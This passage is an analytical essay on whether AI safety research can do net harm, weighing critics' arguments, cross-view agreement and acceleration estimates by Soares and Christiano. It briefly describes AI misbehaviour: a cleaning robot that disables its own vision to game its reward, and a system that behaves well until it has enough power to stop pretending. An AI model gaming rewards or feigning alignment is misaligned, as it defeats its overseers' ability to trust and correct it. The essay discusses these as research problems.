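# Is AI safety research ever net harmful? Where people who disagree about AI risk agree, and where they do not

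## What counts as safety research, and what it would mean for it to do net harm

AI safety research is work meant to reduce harm from AI systems. Some of that harm comes from accidents, where a system fails at a job people rely on it to do. Some comes from misuse, such as a criminal using a chatbot to plan a cyberattack. The most contested kind is loss of control, where a capable system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. Researchers at AI companies, universities, government institutes and charities work on all three, and people who disagree sharply about the dangers of AI mostly accept that some of this work is worth doing. Critics, including some who work in the field, argue that certain safety projects speed up AI development, make deployment more likely or lend respectability to companies that ought to be stopped, and that the world would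 be better off without those projects.

### What safety researchers do

Robustness research tries to keep a model working when its inputs are noisy or unfamiliar, or when an attacker has tampered with them. Alignment research tries to get an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Its best-known product is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs and further training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) explains that this is useful because, on a complex language task, people find it easier to judge an output than to write a good one. That advantage disappears once the work is too hard for people to judge. Researchers are looking for solutions, such as a debate in which a model defends its answer against a copy of itself and a person decides who has won.

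Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, because a model that behaves well in every test might do so for reasons that will not hold elsewhere. Evaluations measure what a model does and what it could do. A dangerous-capability evaluation, for example, tests whether a model can do something harmful, such as help with a cyberattack. Misuse safeguards include filters that keep weapons-related text out of the training data, filters that block harmful requests, and attempts to remove dangerous knowledge a model already has.

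Other defences don't change the model. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and software makers can patch their products faster. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), an agenda that more than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped shape, gives this "societal resilience" its own heading, unlike the 2025 edition. The reason given is that growing incidents of misuse and malfunction have shown that prevention alone is insufficient.

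A formula from hazard analysis shows roughly how the pieces fit together. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, write it as

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

where the multiplication sign means only that the three interact. Robustness work lowers vulnerability. Monitoring, which looks for misuse and hidden behaviour, lowers exposure, and alignment work makes the hazard itself smaller or rarer. They also divide the whole by society's ability to cope with an accident, and much of the resilience work would belong there.

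### Two disputed borders

Researchers have no agreed definition of AI safety research. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks AI research by topic, explains in *How we define AI safety tools* that it found no authoritative journal or accepted standard to go by, so it wrote its own definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI. Their definition includes work on bias, privacy and the concentration of private power, which many people in the field treat as marginal because they think of safety as preventing catastrophes. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety more narrowly, as avoiding unintended harm, and leaves deliberate misuse to "security". When the United States and Britain began to treat safety as mainly a security matter, Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough,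 experts say* (2025) reported that a narrow reading might leave out ethical concerns such as bias.

Published AI safety research is much broader than the public argument about extinction. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers and sorted them by the risk they address. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, such as what an agent might do if it can modify its own code. I would not rely heavily on those proportions, because "robust" was one of the search terms and the review included few preprints and none of the online forums where much alignment theory first appears.

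How a survey defines safety research can also affect how much support it finds. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, described safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following the operator's intentions. Hardly anyone would object to that, and the survey notes that different definitions may explain part of the apparent rise in support since an earlier poll.

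The line between safety research and capabilities research is harder to draw. Capabilities are what an AI system can do, and "general capability" is the common factor behind its scores on many different tasks. Casper and Mindermann describe safety research as making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". But they also call poor reliability and security a leading obstacle to the adoption of AI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps), so progress in these areas is "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard".

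Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term "capability externality" for a gain in capabilities that is a side effect of safety work. For example, training a model to be truthful can mean making it more honest, better at judging how sure it should be, or more accurate, and greater accuracy is an ordinary gain in capability. Training on users' preferences has a similar effect, since users prefer smarter models. Work that improves capabilities can also improve safety. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, makes models more robust as well as more accurate. Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to measure both effects and to favour work that improves safety by more than general progress would have. This is close to what others call differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

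Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, doubts that anyone can sort research by its effects. He gives three reasons in *Defining alignment research*. Important results tend to be useful in ways nobody foresaw. Alignment researchers disagree about which effects are good because they disagree about what the danger is. And most machine-learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities work in the relevant sense, since it only improves performance on a narrow task. He would rather sort research by its character, and favours work on a model's worst behaviour over its average behaviour, and on its internal reasoning over its outward conduct.

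One reader replied that it would be simpler to define alignment research by motive, as any research whose main goal is alignment. Ngo objected that this definition would direct grants to people who profess the right beliefs, and that it works poorly for someone like Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability who may be driven largely by curiosity about how neural networks work. Another commenter thought Olah's work was almost irrelevant to alignment, which lends some support to Ngo's point about disagreement.

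One clear advantage of defining safety research by its aim is that the definition includes research that fails or does harm. If "safety research" meant work that makes the world safer, harmful safety research would be a contradiction in terms.

### Net negative as a sum

A piece of work is net negative if it leaves the world worse off, all effects counted, than if nobody had done it. In words, the sum is:

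harm prevented + ordinary benefits − the cost of AI arriving earlier − the cost of misplaced trust − direct harm from the work − the value of what the researchers would otherwise have done

Ordinary benefits include a more useful product or a better understanding of neural networks. The earlier arrival of advanced AI is a harm if the world would have used the extra time to prepare.

Each harm or benefit is a counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work. Suppose a safety team publishes a technique that also makes chatbots more useful, and a commercial team would have found it a year later. The safety team should be held responsible only for the effects of the technique arriving a year early. The same reasoning applies to benefits. If customers would soon have forced a company to build a filter, a researcher who builds it first can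 claim credit only for the harm it prevents in the meantime.

Critics describe a number of routes by which the costs could outgrow the benefits:

- A safety method makes models more capable, and dangerous systems arrive sooner.
- Safety work removes the visible faults that kept a product off the market, and a company deploys it with the less visible ones still in place.
- Safety programmes bring talent, money and attention to AI companies; *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, an undated forum post, holds that safety activity contributed in varying degrees to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.
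- Weak results create a false sense of security, or feed safetywashing, the presentation of work or products as progress in safety when they are not.
- Where no law requires safeguards, only cautious companies adopt them and reckless ones pull ahead, as *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* argues ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe).
- A study of how a model could help an attacker may itself help an attacker.
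- Campaigns and policy work polarise the public or produce bad regulation.
- A system that reliably obeys its owners helps some of them to seize power.
- Methods of control may wrong AI systems, if those systems have interests that count morally, or may set them against people.
- Safety work draws good researchers away from something more valuable, including other threats to humanity.

Much of the criticism of safety research is that it does not work. That is a serious criticism, but a project with no benefits does harm only if it also makes something worse. Researchers' time blurs the distinction, because a useless project is slightly net negative whenever the people on it would otherwise have done something better. One way to separate useless from harmful work is to ignore what else the researchers could have done, and count a project as harmful only if it still leaves the world worse off,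 rather than much the same. Funders can deal with useless work by choosing better projects, but harmful work may need to stop or stay unpublished.

Judging the field as a whole doesn't tell us whether to fund the next project either. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that one more researcher adds less to a crowded problem, so the average project may be good while the next is worth little. The next project could also be good even if the field has done net harm. Suppose early safety advocates helped start the race between AI companies, and that this outweighs everything the field has achieved since. Nobody can undo that now, and a new grant for, say, DNA screening could still be a good one.

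The few available estimates are rough. *A brief list* very tentatively puts the probability that safety efforts have been net positive so far at about 60%. It also quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who expects the odds to look barely better than even as more considerations come to light, though he still thinks safety is a great cause to work in. Both estimates concern whether the net effect is positive, not how large it is, so even work with a 60% chance of doing some good could be harmful in expectation if the possible harm is much larger.

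### The people who disagree

Those who see AI as a normal technology expect it to change society as electricity and the internet did, over decades and with people in control. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they prefer defences outside the model to restrictions on what companies may release. They also name transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as common ground with their opponents.

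Many researchers who think extinction is unlikely still work on safety because the systems already in use make mistakes and come under attack. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that equating safety with preventing extinction may exclude these researchers and create resistance to safety measures.

Others think the risk of catastrophe is serious but that research on systems like today's can reduce it. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, is one of them. Ngo notes that Christiano has defended research on RLHF and on agents built from language models.

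Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known proponent of the view that alignment research cannot succeed before someone builds a system too powerful to control. On this view, the research has almost no benefit, so the harm from speeding up AI development even slightly can outweigh it. Ngo reports that Yudkowsky considers most existing research useless or actively harmful.

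Some critics are concerned with present harms and corporate power. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, has argued that unchecked digital technologies serve power and profit at the expense of rights and democracy, and that safety has to cover those risks too. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* presents her argument alongside Yudkowsky's suspicion that AI bias researchers want to broaden the meaning of every term for efforts to prevent extinction.

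Other people, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, want faster progress and count delay as a harm in its own right. One reply to *A brief list* argues more mildly that AI may prove very beneficial and its risks easy to overcome, in which case safety work has delayed the benefits and diverted talent and money. Anyone who thinks so would count AI's earlier arrival as a benefit rather than a harm, and would count it in a safety project's favor if the project happened to speed AI up.

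## Why people who disagree about AI risk can still support some safety research

Someone who expects AI to end in disaster and someone who expects it to resemble electricity can back the same research project for different reasons. The argument that they should has three premises. First, unreliable systems do damage whatever one believes about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost any mental task. Second, even a small chance of catastrophe justifies precautions that require few resources. Third, research can help people who doubt the danger find out whether they are right.

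### Unreliable systems

An early attempt to put safety on this footing is now ten years old. Much of the public discussion of AI accidents at the time concerned superintelligent agents with badly specified goals. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, thought that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios", and that doing so led to vague speculation. They described five practical problems instead, using an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

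- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking:** its designers reward it for an office free of messes, so it disables its own vision and finds none.
- **Scalable oversight:** it should bin sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but nobody has time to check every item.
- **Safe exploration:** it should try out new ways of mopping, but not on an electrical socket.
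- **Distributional shift:** habits that it learned in an office turn out to be dangerous in a factory.

None of these problems has an easy fix. A designer might try to prevent side effects by penalising the robot for any change to its surroundings, but then the robot would also try to stop other people from changing them. A researcher can work on this problem without any opinion about superintelligence. Much of the field would also look familiar to other engineers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh compare research on keeping a learning agent within limits to control theory, and research on noisy data to reliability engineering.

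Amodei and colleagues also expected that solving these problems would help people build "increasingly useful, relevant, and important AI systems". They counted this side benefit to AI capabilities as a reason to do the work.

People can want better methods for auditing and interpreting models without believing in superintelligence, because products already in use have flaws too. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis in hospital patients. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is of no use for predicting an illness the doctor has yet to notice. Better auditing and interpretability methods might have caught the mistake.

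People who agree about the problem still disagree about the remedy. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, looked at real incidents and found that the field's technical vocabulary covered only some of what had gone wrong. They want the field to consider the people and institutions around a system as well. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, likewise attributes harm to the model, its users and the setting together. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) goes further, arguing that technical solutions cannot make AI safe on their own. It recommends senior posts for safety staff and rewards for employees who are relentlessly critical. Somebody who accepts all this could agree that unreliable AI is a serious problem and still think that most technical safety research is aimed at the wrong part of it.

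### Cheap precaution

The philosopher Richard Chappell has tried to state the least that anyone needs to believe in order to worry about AI. Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, reasons as follows:

1. Somebody will build superintelligence eventually, and a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that it happens within five years.
2. The stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would survive for long afterwards.
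3. Even without sudden jumps in capability, people could gradually lose their power over events.
4. Society should not neglect credible near-term risks of this kind. A 1% chance, within a decade, of building something that humanity might not survive is enough to qualify.

He concludes that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautions. The 1% is the chance that superintelligence arrives, not that it kills everyone, so a person can accept the whole argument and still expect things to go well.

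The most detailed reply came from fergusq, a commenter who works as an AI researcher. He thinks the chance of superintelligence in any given decade is far below 1%, because current models cannot recognise which abilities they lack and efficiently learn them. He quotes Ada Lovelace, who warned in 1843 against "exaggerated ideas" about Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine. Another century passed before anyone built a general-purpose electronic computer. Chappell answered that Lovelace could have been 99% sure of hitting an obstacle and still left 1% for rapid progress. Chappell's argument seems stronger. Fergusq gives good reasons to think that superintelligence is not close, but being more than 99% sure requires much stronger ones, especially when he admits that nobody knows which breakthroughs superintelligence would need.

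Fergusq's other objections do not depend on the odds. Effective altruists, who try to spend money or time where it is most useful, commonly judge a cause by its importance, its tractability (how much difference extra work would make) and its neglectedness. Fergusq argues that AI risk is no longer neglected, since large companies, governments and universities all work on it. This affects how much good another donation would do, but not the value of the existing research. David Mathers, another commenter, gives his own money to animal welfare but thinks society should spend something on the risk of AI in the next ten years.

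The objection about tractability is more damaging. Fergusq says nobody can study a technology that does not exist, and most safety research pursues "unimportant sidetracks". He overstates the first point, because researchers can study deception and other misbehaviour in existing models. But Chappell replied that he didn't know enough about safety research to comment. Chappell's argument gives people a reason to want something done about AI risk, but no reason to think current safety research would help.

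A third commenter, Vasco Grilo, put the risk of human extinction over the next ten years at one in ten million. Even he agreed that there should be some investigation and some precautions, though he did not think them urgent. A rough calculation shows how much the number matters. Suppose that $1 billion of research would remove 1% of the extinction risk, and count only the 8 billion or so people alive today:

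Expected lives saved = 8 billion × probability of extinction × share of the risk removed

If the probability is one in a thousand (say, a 1% chance of superintelligence and a 10% chance that it then kills everyone), the research saves 80,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each. With Grilo's figure, it saves eight, at $125 million each. People who accept either estimate should pay for a precaution if it is cheap enough, but the most they should pay is ten thousand times higher under the first estimate.

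By the same formula, if the research increases the risk by 1%, those 80,000 lives are lost instead of saved. High stakes magnify harm as much as benefit, so they are not a reason to support a project that could easily turn out to be either harmful or helpful.

### What the sceptics accept

Narayanan and Kapoor reject much of Chappell's reasoning but still want more research on AI risk. *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) starts by distinguishing between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Electric power took almost 40 years to raise productivity, because owners first had to redesign their factories around it. If AI spreads at a similar pace, institutions will have time to notice and correct failures.

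Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can make a model safe by working on the model alone. An attacker might use a chatbot to write a phishing email, a message that tricks an employee into giving up a password. The chatbot receives only a request for a persuasive email, with nothing to show whether it comes from a criminal or a marketing department. The best defences are outside the model, in email filters, browsers and staff training. Narayanan and Kapoor credit alignment with reducing harmful and biased outputs, but they consider it a weak defence against a determined attacker.

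Narayanan and Kapoor treat catastrophic misalignment in much the same way. In one thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more. They reply that no company would give such power to a system that had not proved itself in smaller jobs. A robot that stole paperclips when asked to fetch some quickly, for example, would not be trusted with larger ones. A more worrying possibility is that a system behaves well only until it has enough power to stop pretending. They call this an engineering problem, though an important one, and expect researchers to make progress on it partly by examining the insides of models. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, arguing that controlling an advanced system is not enough unless the system is also aligned. The group wrote the AI 2027 scenario and has also produced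 a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor.

The third premise, that research can inform people who doubt the risk, follows naturally from what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by a "speculative" risk, one whose true value may be zero. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course or it wasn't, and further measurements showed which. A 10% chance of nuclear war is different, because it depends on events that have not happened yet. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in the same class as the asteroid, so research can help to establish whether the true risk is zero. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who is far more worried than they are, also says in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that extinction deserves special attention "if only to make sure that" its probability is tiny.

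Doubters might not commission the same studies as people who are more worried about AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that safety researchers concentrate on harmful capabilities and know very little about how attackers use AI. They call research funding an area where "compromise is healthy" and suggest joint projects between researchers with opposing views. Research may narrow the dispute, but they expect some disagreement to remain however much evidence there is, because the two camps differ over what counts as evidence.

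Narayanan and Kapoor do not accept calculations that multiply a small probability by an enormous loss. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, but no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' guesses differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Their examples of these "no regret" policies include research on AI risks, early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

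Some work that others regard as safety research fails their test. They oppose most attempts to make models "forget" knowledge that has both good and bad uses, because they think this concentrates control in the hands of a few developers, which makes society less resilient and AI risks worse in the long run. They admit that one of their own proposals, the open release of models, could make a superintelligence harder to control if their view of superintelligence is wrong.

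In October 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor conceded more to the other side. They wrote that policymakers are drastically underinvesting in protection against AI risks, and that one can see this without considering superintelligence. Their main example is the failure to prepare for pandemics. A 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1–2 per person a year. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 flu pandemic, but governments never carried out most of them. Cybersecurity seems even worse to them, because hardly anyone in the field studies how attacks could spread across the whole internet. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems* and now heads Anthropic, has warned that swarms of AI agents might take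 over the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor find his wording exaggerated but think the possibility deserves study.

In his slides on the 2025 essay, Narayanan was more optimistic about how prepared the world is for catastrophic risks: "We have work to do but we're on track."

Narayanan and Kapoor still reject the arguments for extinction risk. They consider the people who make them sincere but mistaken, and the warnings counterproductive. They also object to treating biological weapons as an AI safety problem that alignment could solve. They think AI amplifies an existing danger, and that the defences that matter are those that would stop any bioterrorist, such as restrictions on dangerous materials. Their later essay therefore makes a stronger case for agreement on resilience, but it offers little support for alignment research.

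### Every view supports something, but not the same thing

It is easy to slide from "every view supports some safety research" to "some safety research is supported by every view". The second statement doesn't follow from the first. Every guest at a dinner may like something on the menu without there being any dish that they all like. If S(v, p) means that view v supports project p, the two statements are:

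- For every v there is some p such that S(v, p).
- There is some p such that, for every v, S(v, p).

The table below applies this to four projects and four views. The scores are illustrative and do not come from a survey. They run from +2 (a lot of net good) to −2 (a lot of net harm).

| Project | AI is a normal technology | Catastrophe is a serious risk that today's research can reduce | Alignment research cannot succeed in time | Present harms and corporate power matter most |
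|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening hospital software against attack | +2 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Interpretability | +1 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Training models to be more helpful | +2 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Testing models for weapons knowledge | −1 | +2 | +1 | −1 |

The hospital project protects patients whichever view of AI risk is right. Interpretability research could help an auditor learn why a model rejected a mortgage application, or help a developer detect deception, but people who think alignment will come too late may expect this research mainly to speed up AI. More helpful models are good news if AI is a normal technology, though less welcome to people who fear more powerful systems or the growing power of the companies that sell them. Tests for weapons knowledge might persuade a government to halt a dangerous project, but someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's opinion of bioterrorism might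 reply that the tests draw attention away from laboratories and suppliers.

People in each camp would dispute some of these scores. Paul Christiano, who defends RLHF, might well give helpfulness training a positive score. Narayanan and Kapoor support early warning systems and might approve of a well-designed weapons test.

Every column contains at least one positive score, so every view supports at least one project. The hospital project has a positive score in every column, so every view supports it. Without the hospital project, each view would still support at least one of the remaining three, but each of those three has a negative score in at least one column. So even when every view supports some project, there may be no single project that they all support. That depends on which projects are on the list.

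People usually make this mistake because the term "safety research" covers many kinds of work. A company might point out that nearly everyone supports safety research and then ask for money to make its chatbot more helpful, even though much of that support may be for things like the hospital project.

One cautious rule would be to fund only projects that are not harmful under any of the views, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for policies that do no harm if their assumptions fail. Only the hospital project in the table passes, and the rule would be just as strict for research outside the table. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions that might reduce the risk of extinction, included directions with possible harmful side effects, because leaving them out would have produced "a very empty document".

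A less strict funder could weight each view by how likely it is to be right. With equal weights, interpretability averages +0.75, testing for weapons knowledge +0.25 and helpfulness training −0.5. If the funder gives half the weight to AI as a normal technology and divides the rest equally among the other views, helpfulness training rises to about +0.33 and the weapons tests fall to about −0.17. Whether these two projects average above or below zero therefore depends on the weights. The averages also assume that a +2 means the same amount of good on every view, which is doubtful when one view is about phishing and another is about extinction.

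Even if people agreed on a project, they could still disagree about its budget. Grilo and Chappell both want some investigation, but might disagree about almost every dollar after the first few million. Other causes also compete for money and attention. *Promoting x-risks from AI as a global priority is likely to* quotes Richards, who thinks that politicians remember only a few points from any discussion, and that a warning about extinction will displace one about biased mortgage decisions. Bengio answers that democracies discuss many problems at once, and that nobody asks climate campaigners to keep quiet for the sake of child labourers. He is right that the two concerns are compatible in principle, but money granted to one research project is not available to another.

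It also matters who does the work. AI companies have access to their own models that outsiders lack, but they have a commercial interest in the results. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that if only a few companies know how to build the most advanced models, only their employees will be able to study them closely. Even the hospital project could lose its unanimous support. A hospital's own engineers might harden its software to protect patients, but if the software's vendor did the same work to market an unproven diagnostic tool to more hospitals, people concerned with present harms and corporate power might well oppose it.

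## How safety research could speed up AI development or deployment

Most versions of the charge that safety research speeds up AI start from the idea of differential technological development. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom thought bans would rarely stop a technology with large commercial potential, but that people could still influence how fast each technology developed, and perhaps which came first. He therefore proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. *Differential technology development*, by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, credits the concept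 to Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* and explores when such a policy might be workable.

It is hard to decide which technologies are protective. In 2002, Bostrom included superintelligence in a list of technologies worth promoting because he thought it could help people defend themselves against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would classify it that way today. He also discusses the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States. Many analysts thought that this defensive technology would make a country more likely to strike first, because it would have less to fear from retaliation. Some arguments against safety research rest on the same concern that protection makes people more willing to do dangerous things.

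### Research that needs calendar time

Researchers often defend a project that improves capabilities by saying that it improves alignment more. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *A note about differential technological development* that most such projects do more harm than good. His reason is that some research takes a long time however many people work on it. He illustrates this with a simplified model in which it takes 1,000 person-years to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do any intellectual work a person can:

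- 900 person-years split into five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. It would take 180 people five years, or 1,800 people ten years if only 10% of them did the job correctly, and only half the time.
- The other 100 person-years form four chunks, each of which takes 25 years from start to finish. Four people can work on the four chunks side by side, but nobody can finish a chunk sooner.

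If AGI is 26 years away and people start on all four 25-year chunks today, they finish with a year to spare. Suppose a project completes all 900 person-years of parallel work but, as a side effect, brings AGI two years closer. AGI then arrives in year 24, one year before each chunk would be finished. Researchers have done 996 of the 1,000 person-years of alignment work (900 + 4 × 24), but they haven't solved alignment in time. On a simple count, the project helped alignment far more than capabilities, since it did 90% of the alignment work and took only 8% off the time to AGI. It still did harm if other people would have done the parallel work during those 26 years anyway.

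A small extension of the model shows how much depends on that "if". Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 50 years from now. The serial work then finishes in time with probability 25/40, or 62.5%. Losing two years lowers this to 23/40, or 57.5%. If q is the chance that others would have finished the parallel work in time, whatever the date, the project does harm when

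q × 62.5% > 57.5%

which means when q is above 92%. If the project costs ten years instead of two, it does harm whenever q is above 60%. So the sign depends on how much time the project costs and on whether the work it does was really what the field was short of.

Soares thinks the field is short of serial work. He doubts that anyone could have produced general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's reworking of algebraic geometry, without years of mostly solitary thought. Technical fields also tend to build on slightly bad concepts until a new generation replaces them. If alignment needs three rounds of this, a five-year rush will not be enough, even if the world's best minds join. Observing how current models behave is much easier to divide among many people. He has also argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", because each talented newcomer tends to start a new line of work, so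 four times as many people do not finish in a quarter of the time. One reader replied that almost no collective project speeds up in proportion to its staff, least of all in software.

One commenter on *A note about differential technological development* asked whether building AGI also requires serial work. If it does, a safety project that speeds up only the parallel part of capabilities research doesn't bring AGI any closer. Soares's conclusion therefore holds only if alignment depends on new concepts and AGI mostly doesn't. People who expect AGI to come from larger versions of current methods may find that plausible.

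Others doubted that alignment research is so serial. One pointed out that all of Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering speeds up a great deal in wartime. A defender answered that alignment is not yet engineering, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle. Another reader thought that practical alignment methods, without deep theory, might be enough to align AI about as capable as people, which could then help align its successors. On that view, the four chunks are much shorter than 25 years, or unnecessary.

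Soares wants alignment research to continue, and expects that if things go well, progress in alignment will be the main reason. He is more favourable to abstract theory even when it might advance capabilities, partly because it is serial work, where each step depends on the last, and partly because theorists are less likely to publish record-breaking systems. He admits that unusual research could shorten the time to AGI by more than mainstream research, because someone else would soon have made the mainstream discovery anyway. Separately, he asked people to stop deliberately advancing capabilities, but exempted alignment researchers who do so occasionally and with regret. One reader objected that everyone would claim the exemption.

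### Estimating the trade

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, disputes a common justification for advancing AI capabilities, which is that somebody else would soon have made the same discovery. It argues that progress compounds, so a small advance today can bring catastrophe much closer. It mainly criticizes people who deliberately speed up AI in the hope of making it safer.

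Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that compounding does not have this effect in the model that Conjecture drew. Suppose that capability grows exponentially:

C(t) = C₀e^(kt)

A discovery worth six months of progress puts the field six months ahead of where it would have been, and it stays six months ahead. The gap in capability between the two paths widens, but every later milestone arrives only six months early. Conjecture answered that it had meant the graph as a reminder, and that an early discovery can attract investment, which then grows. That investment would bring later milestones forward by more than six months only if it raised the growth rate k, and neither side had measured whether it does.

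The two sides disagree even about a well-known example. Language models often do better if they write out their reasoning step by step. According to Conjecture, people around the text game AI Dungeon knew this a few years before it became widely known, and the delay made progress much slower. Christiano, whose defence of RLHF Conjecture's post quotes, replied that anyone who wanted a model to do mathematics would have tried it. He thinks the method spread when models became good enough to benefit from it, and that the delay made almost no difference.

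In the discussion of *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Christiano proposed a way to compare the time lost with the safety gained. It uses three numbers:

- **A** is the number of people working on existential safety, meaning protection against threats to humanity's survival, divided by the number of researchers in AI as a whole. He guesses 1% to 10%, depending on how broadly one defines the work.
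- **B** is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities, compared with how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. He guesses 10%.
- **C** is how bad it is for capabilities to arrive a month sooner, compared with how good it is for safety research to be a month further on. He guesses 10.

If safety researchers advance their own field by a month, they bring capabilities forward by roughly A × B months, and each of those months does C times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good. So

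harm ÷ benefit = A × B × C

Christiano's figures put the ratio between 1% and 10%. The table below covers one year of safety research, with A set to 3% and C set to 10. The optimistic case uses his value for B, and the pessimistic case uses 10, which he says critics often seem to have in mind for good alignment work.

| | Optimistic (B = 0.1) | Pessimistic (B = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety progress | 12 months | 12 months |
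| Capabilities arrive sooner by | 0.036 months (about a day) | 3.6 months |
| Harm, in months of safety progress | 0.36 | 36 |
| Net effect, in months of safety progress | +11.6 | −24 |

On these assumptions, the field as a whole does net harm only if B exceeds about 3.3, meaning that safety researchers speed up capabilities by accident more than three times as much as they could on purpose. That seems unlikely for the average researcher, but a single influential result could have that large an effect, and critics usually cite RLHF as an example.

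Christiano made two adjustments in safety research's favour. First, much of what brings AGI closer is companies buying more computing power, learning from their products and training more staff, rather than research. Allowing for this, he put the harm nearer 1% of the benefit. Second, avoiding every topic that might help capabilities would hold back safety work. He guessed that safety researchers would lose at least two to four times as much by giving up 30% of possible topics as they would if the whole field shrank by 30%, because they would crowd into the remaining topics.

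He considered B the most interesting disagreement, but Soares's objection mostly concerns C. If the field is short of calendar time, losing a month could be far worse than losing ten months of research that many people can do in parallel. With A at 3% and B at 10%, C would have to be above 333 for safety research to do harm. Christiano did not think alignment depended so heavily on serial work, and complained that Soares had offered no real evidence that it did. The examples from the history of science show that some great theories needed years of thought, but not that alignment needs such a theory.

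The formula also treats every month as equally valuable, which Christiano himself doubted. He thought that rapid progress now could mean slower progress later, because it uses up an "overhang", the gap between what existing methods can do and what anyone has yet made them do. Suppose an advance costs one year now but makes progress slower later, so that people get half a year back. If a year close to AGI is worth twice as much for safety work as a year today, the sum is

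(−1 × 1) + (0.5 × 2) = 0

and the advance does no net harm. Christiano expected later years to be worth more because researchers would have more dangerous systems to study and society would take the problem more seriously. He still thought that faster progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. Conjecture preferred to draw the line at its predecessor, GPT-2.

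### Safer systems that companies are readier to release

Safety research could raise the total risk even if it made no model more capable. Nathan Barnard suggests it could do this by weakening a company's two main reasons to hold back a powerful system. The first is that the system makes mistakes that ruin its commercial value, like a household robot that cleans well but occasionally kills a baby. The second is that the system might kill the people who release it.

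A company will take more risk than is good for everyone else. Its executives care about their own lives and the company's profits, but most of the harm from human extinction would fall on other people. Suppose they would release a system with up to a 5% risk of catastrophe, when the public should accept no more than 0.1%. At first the risk is 20%, so they don't release the system and nobody is exposed to it. Then researchers reduce the risk to 4%, and the company releases it. The total risk has risen from zero to 4%, even though the system is five times safer.

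Companies are less predictable than that, so it is better to use probabilities:

Total risk = P(release) × P(catastrophe if released)

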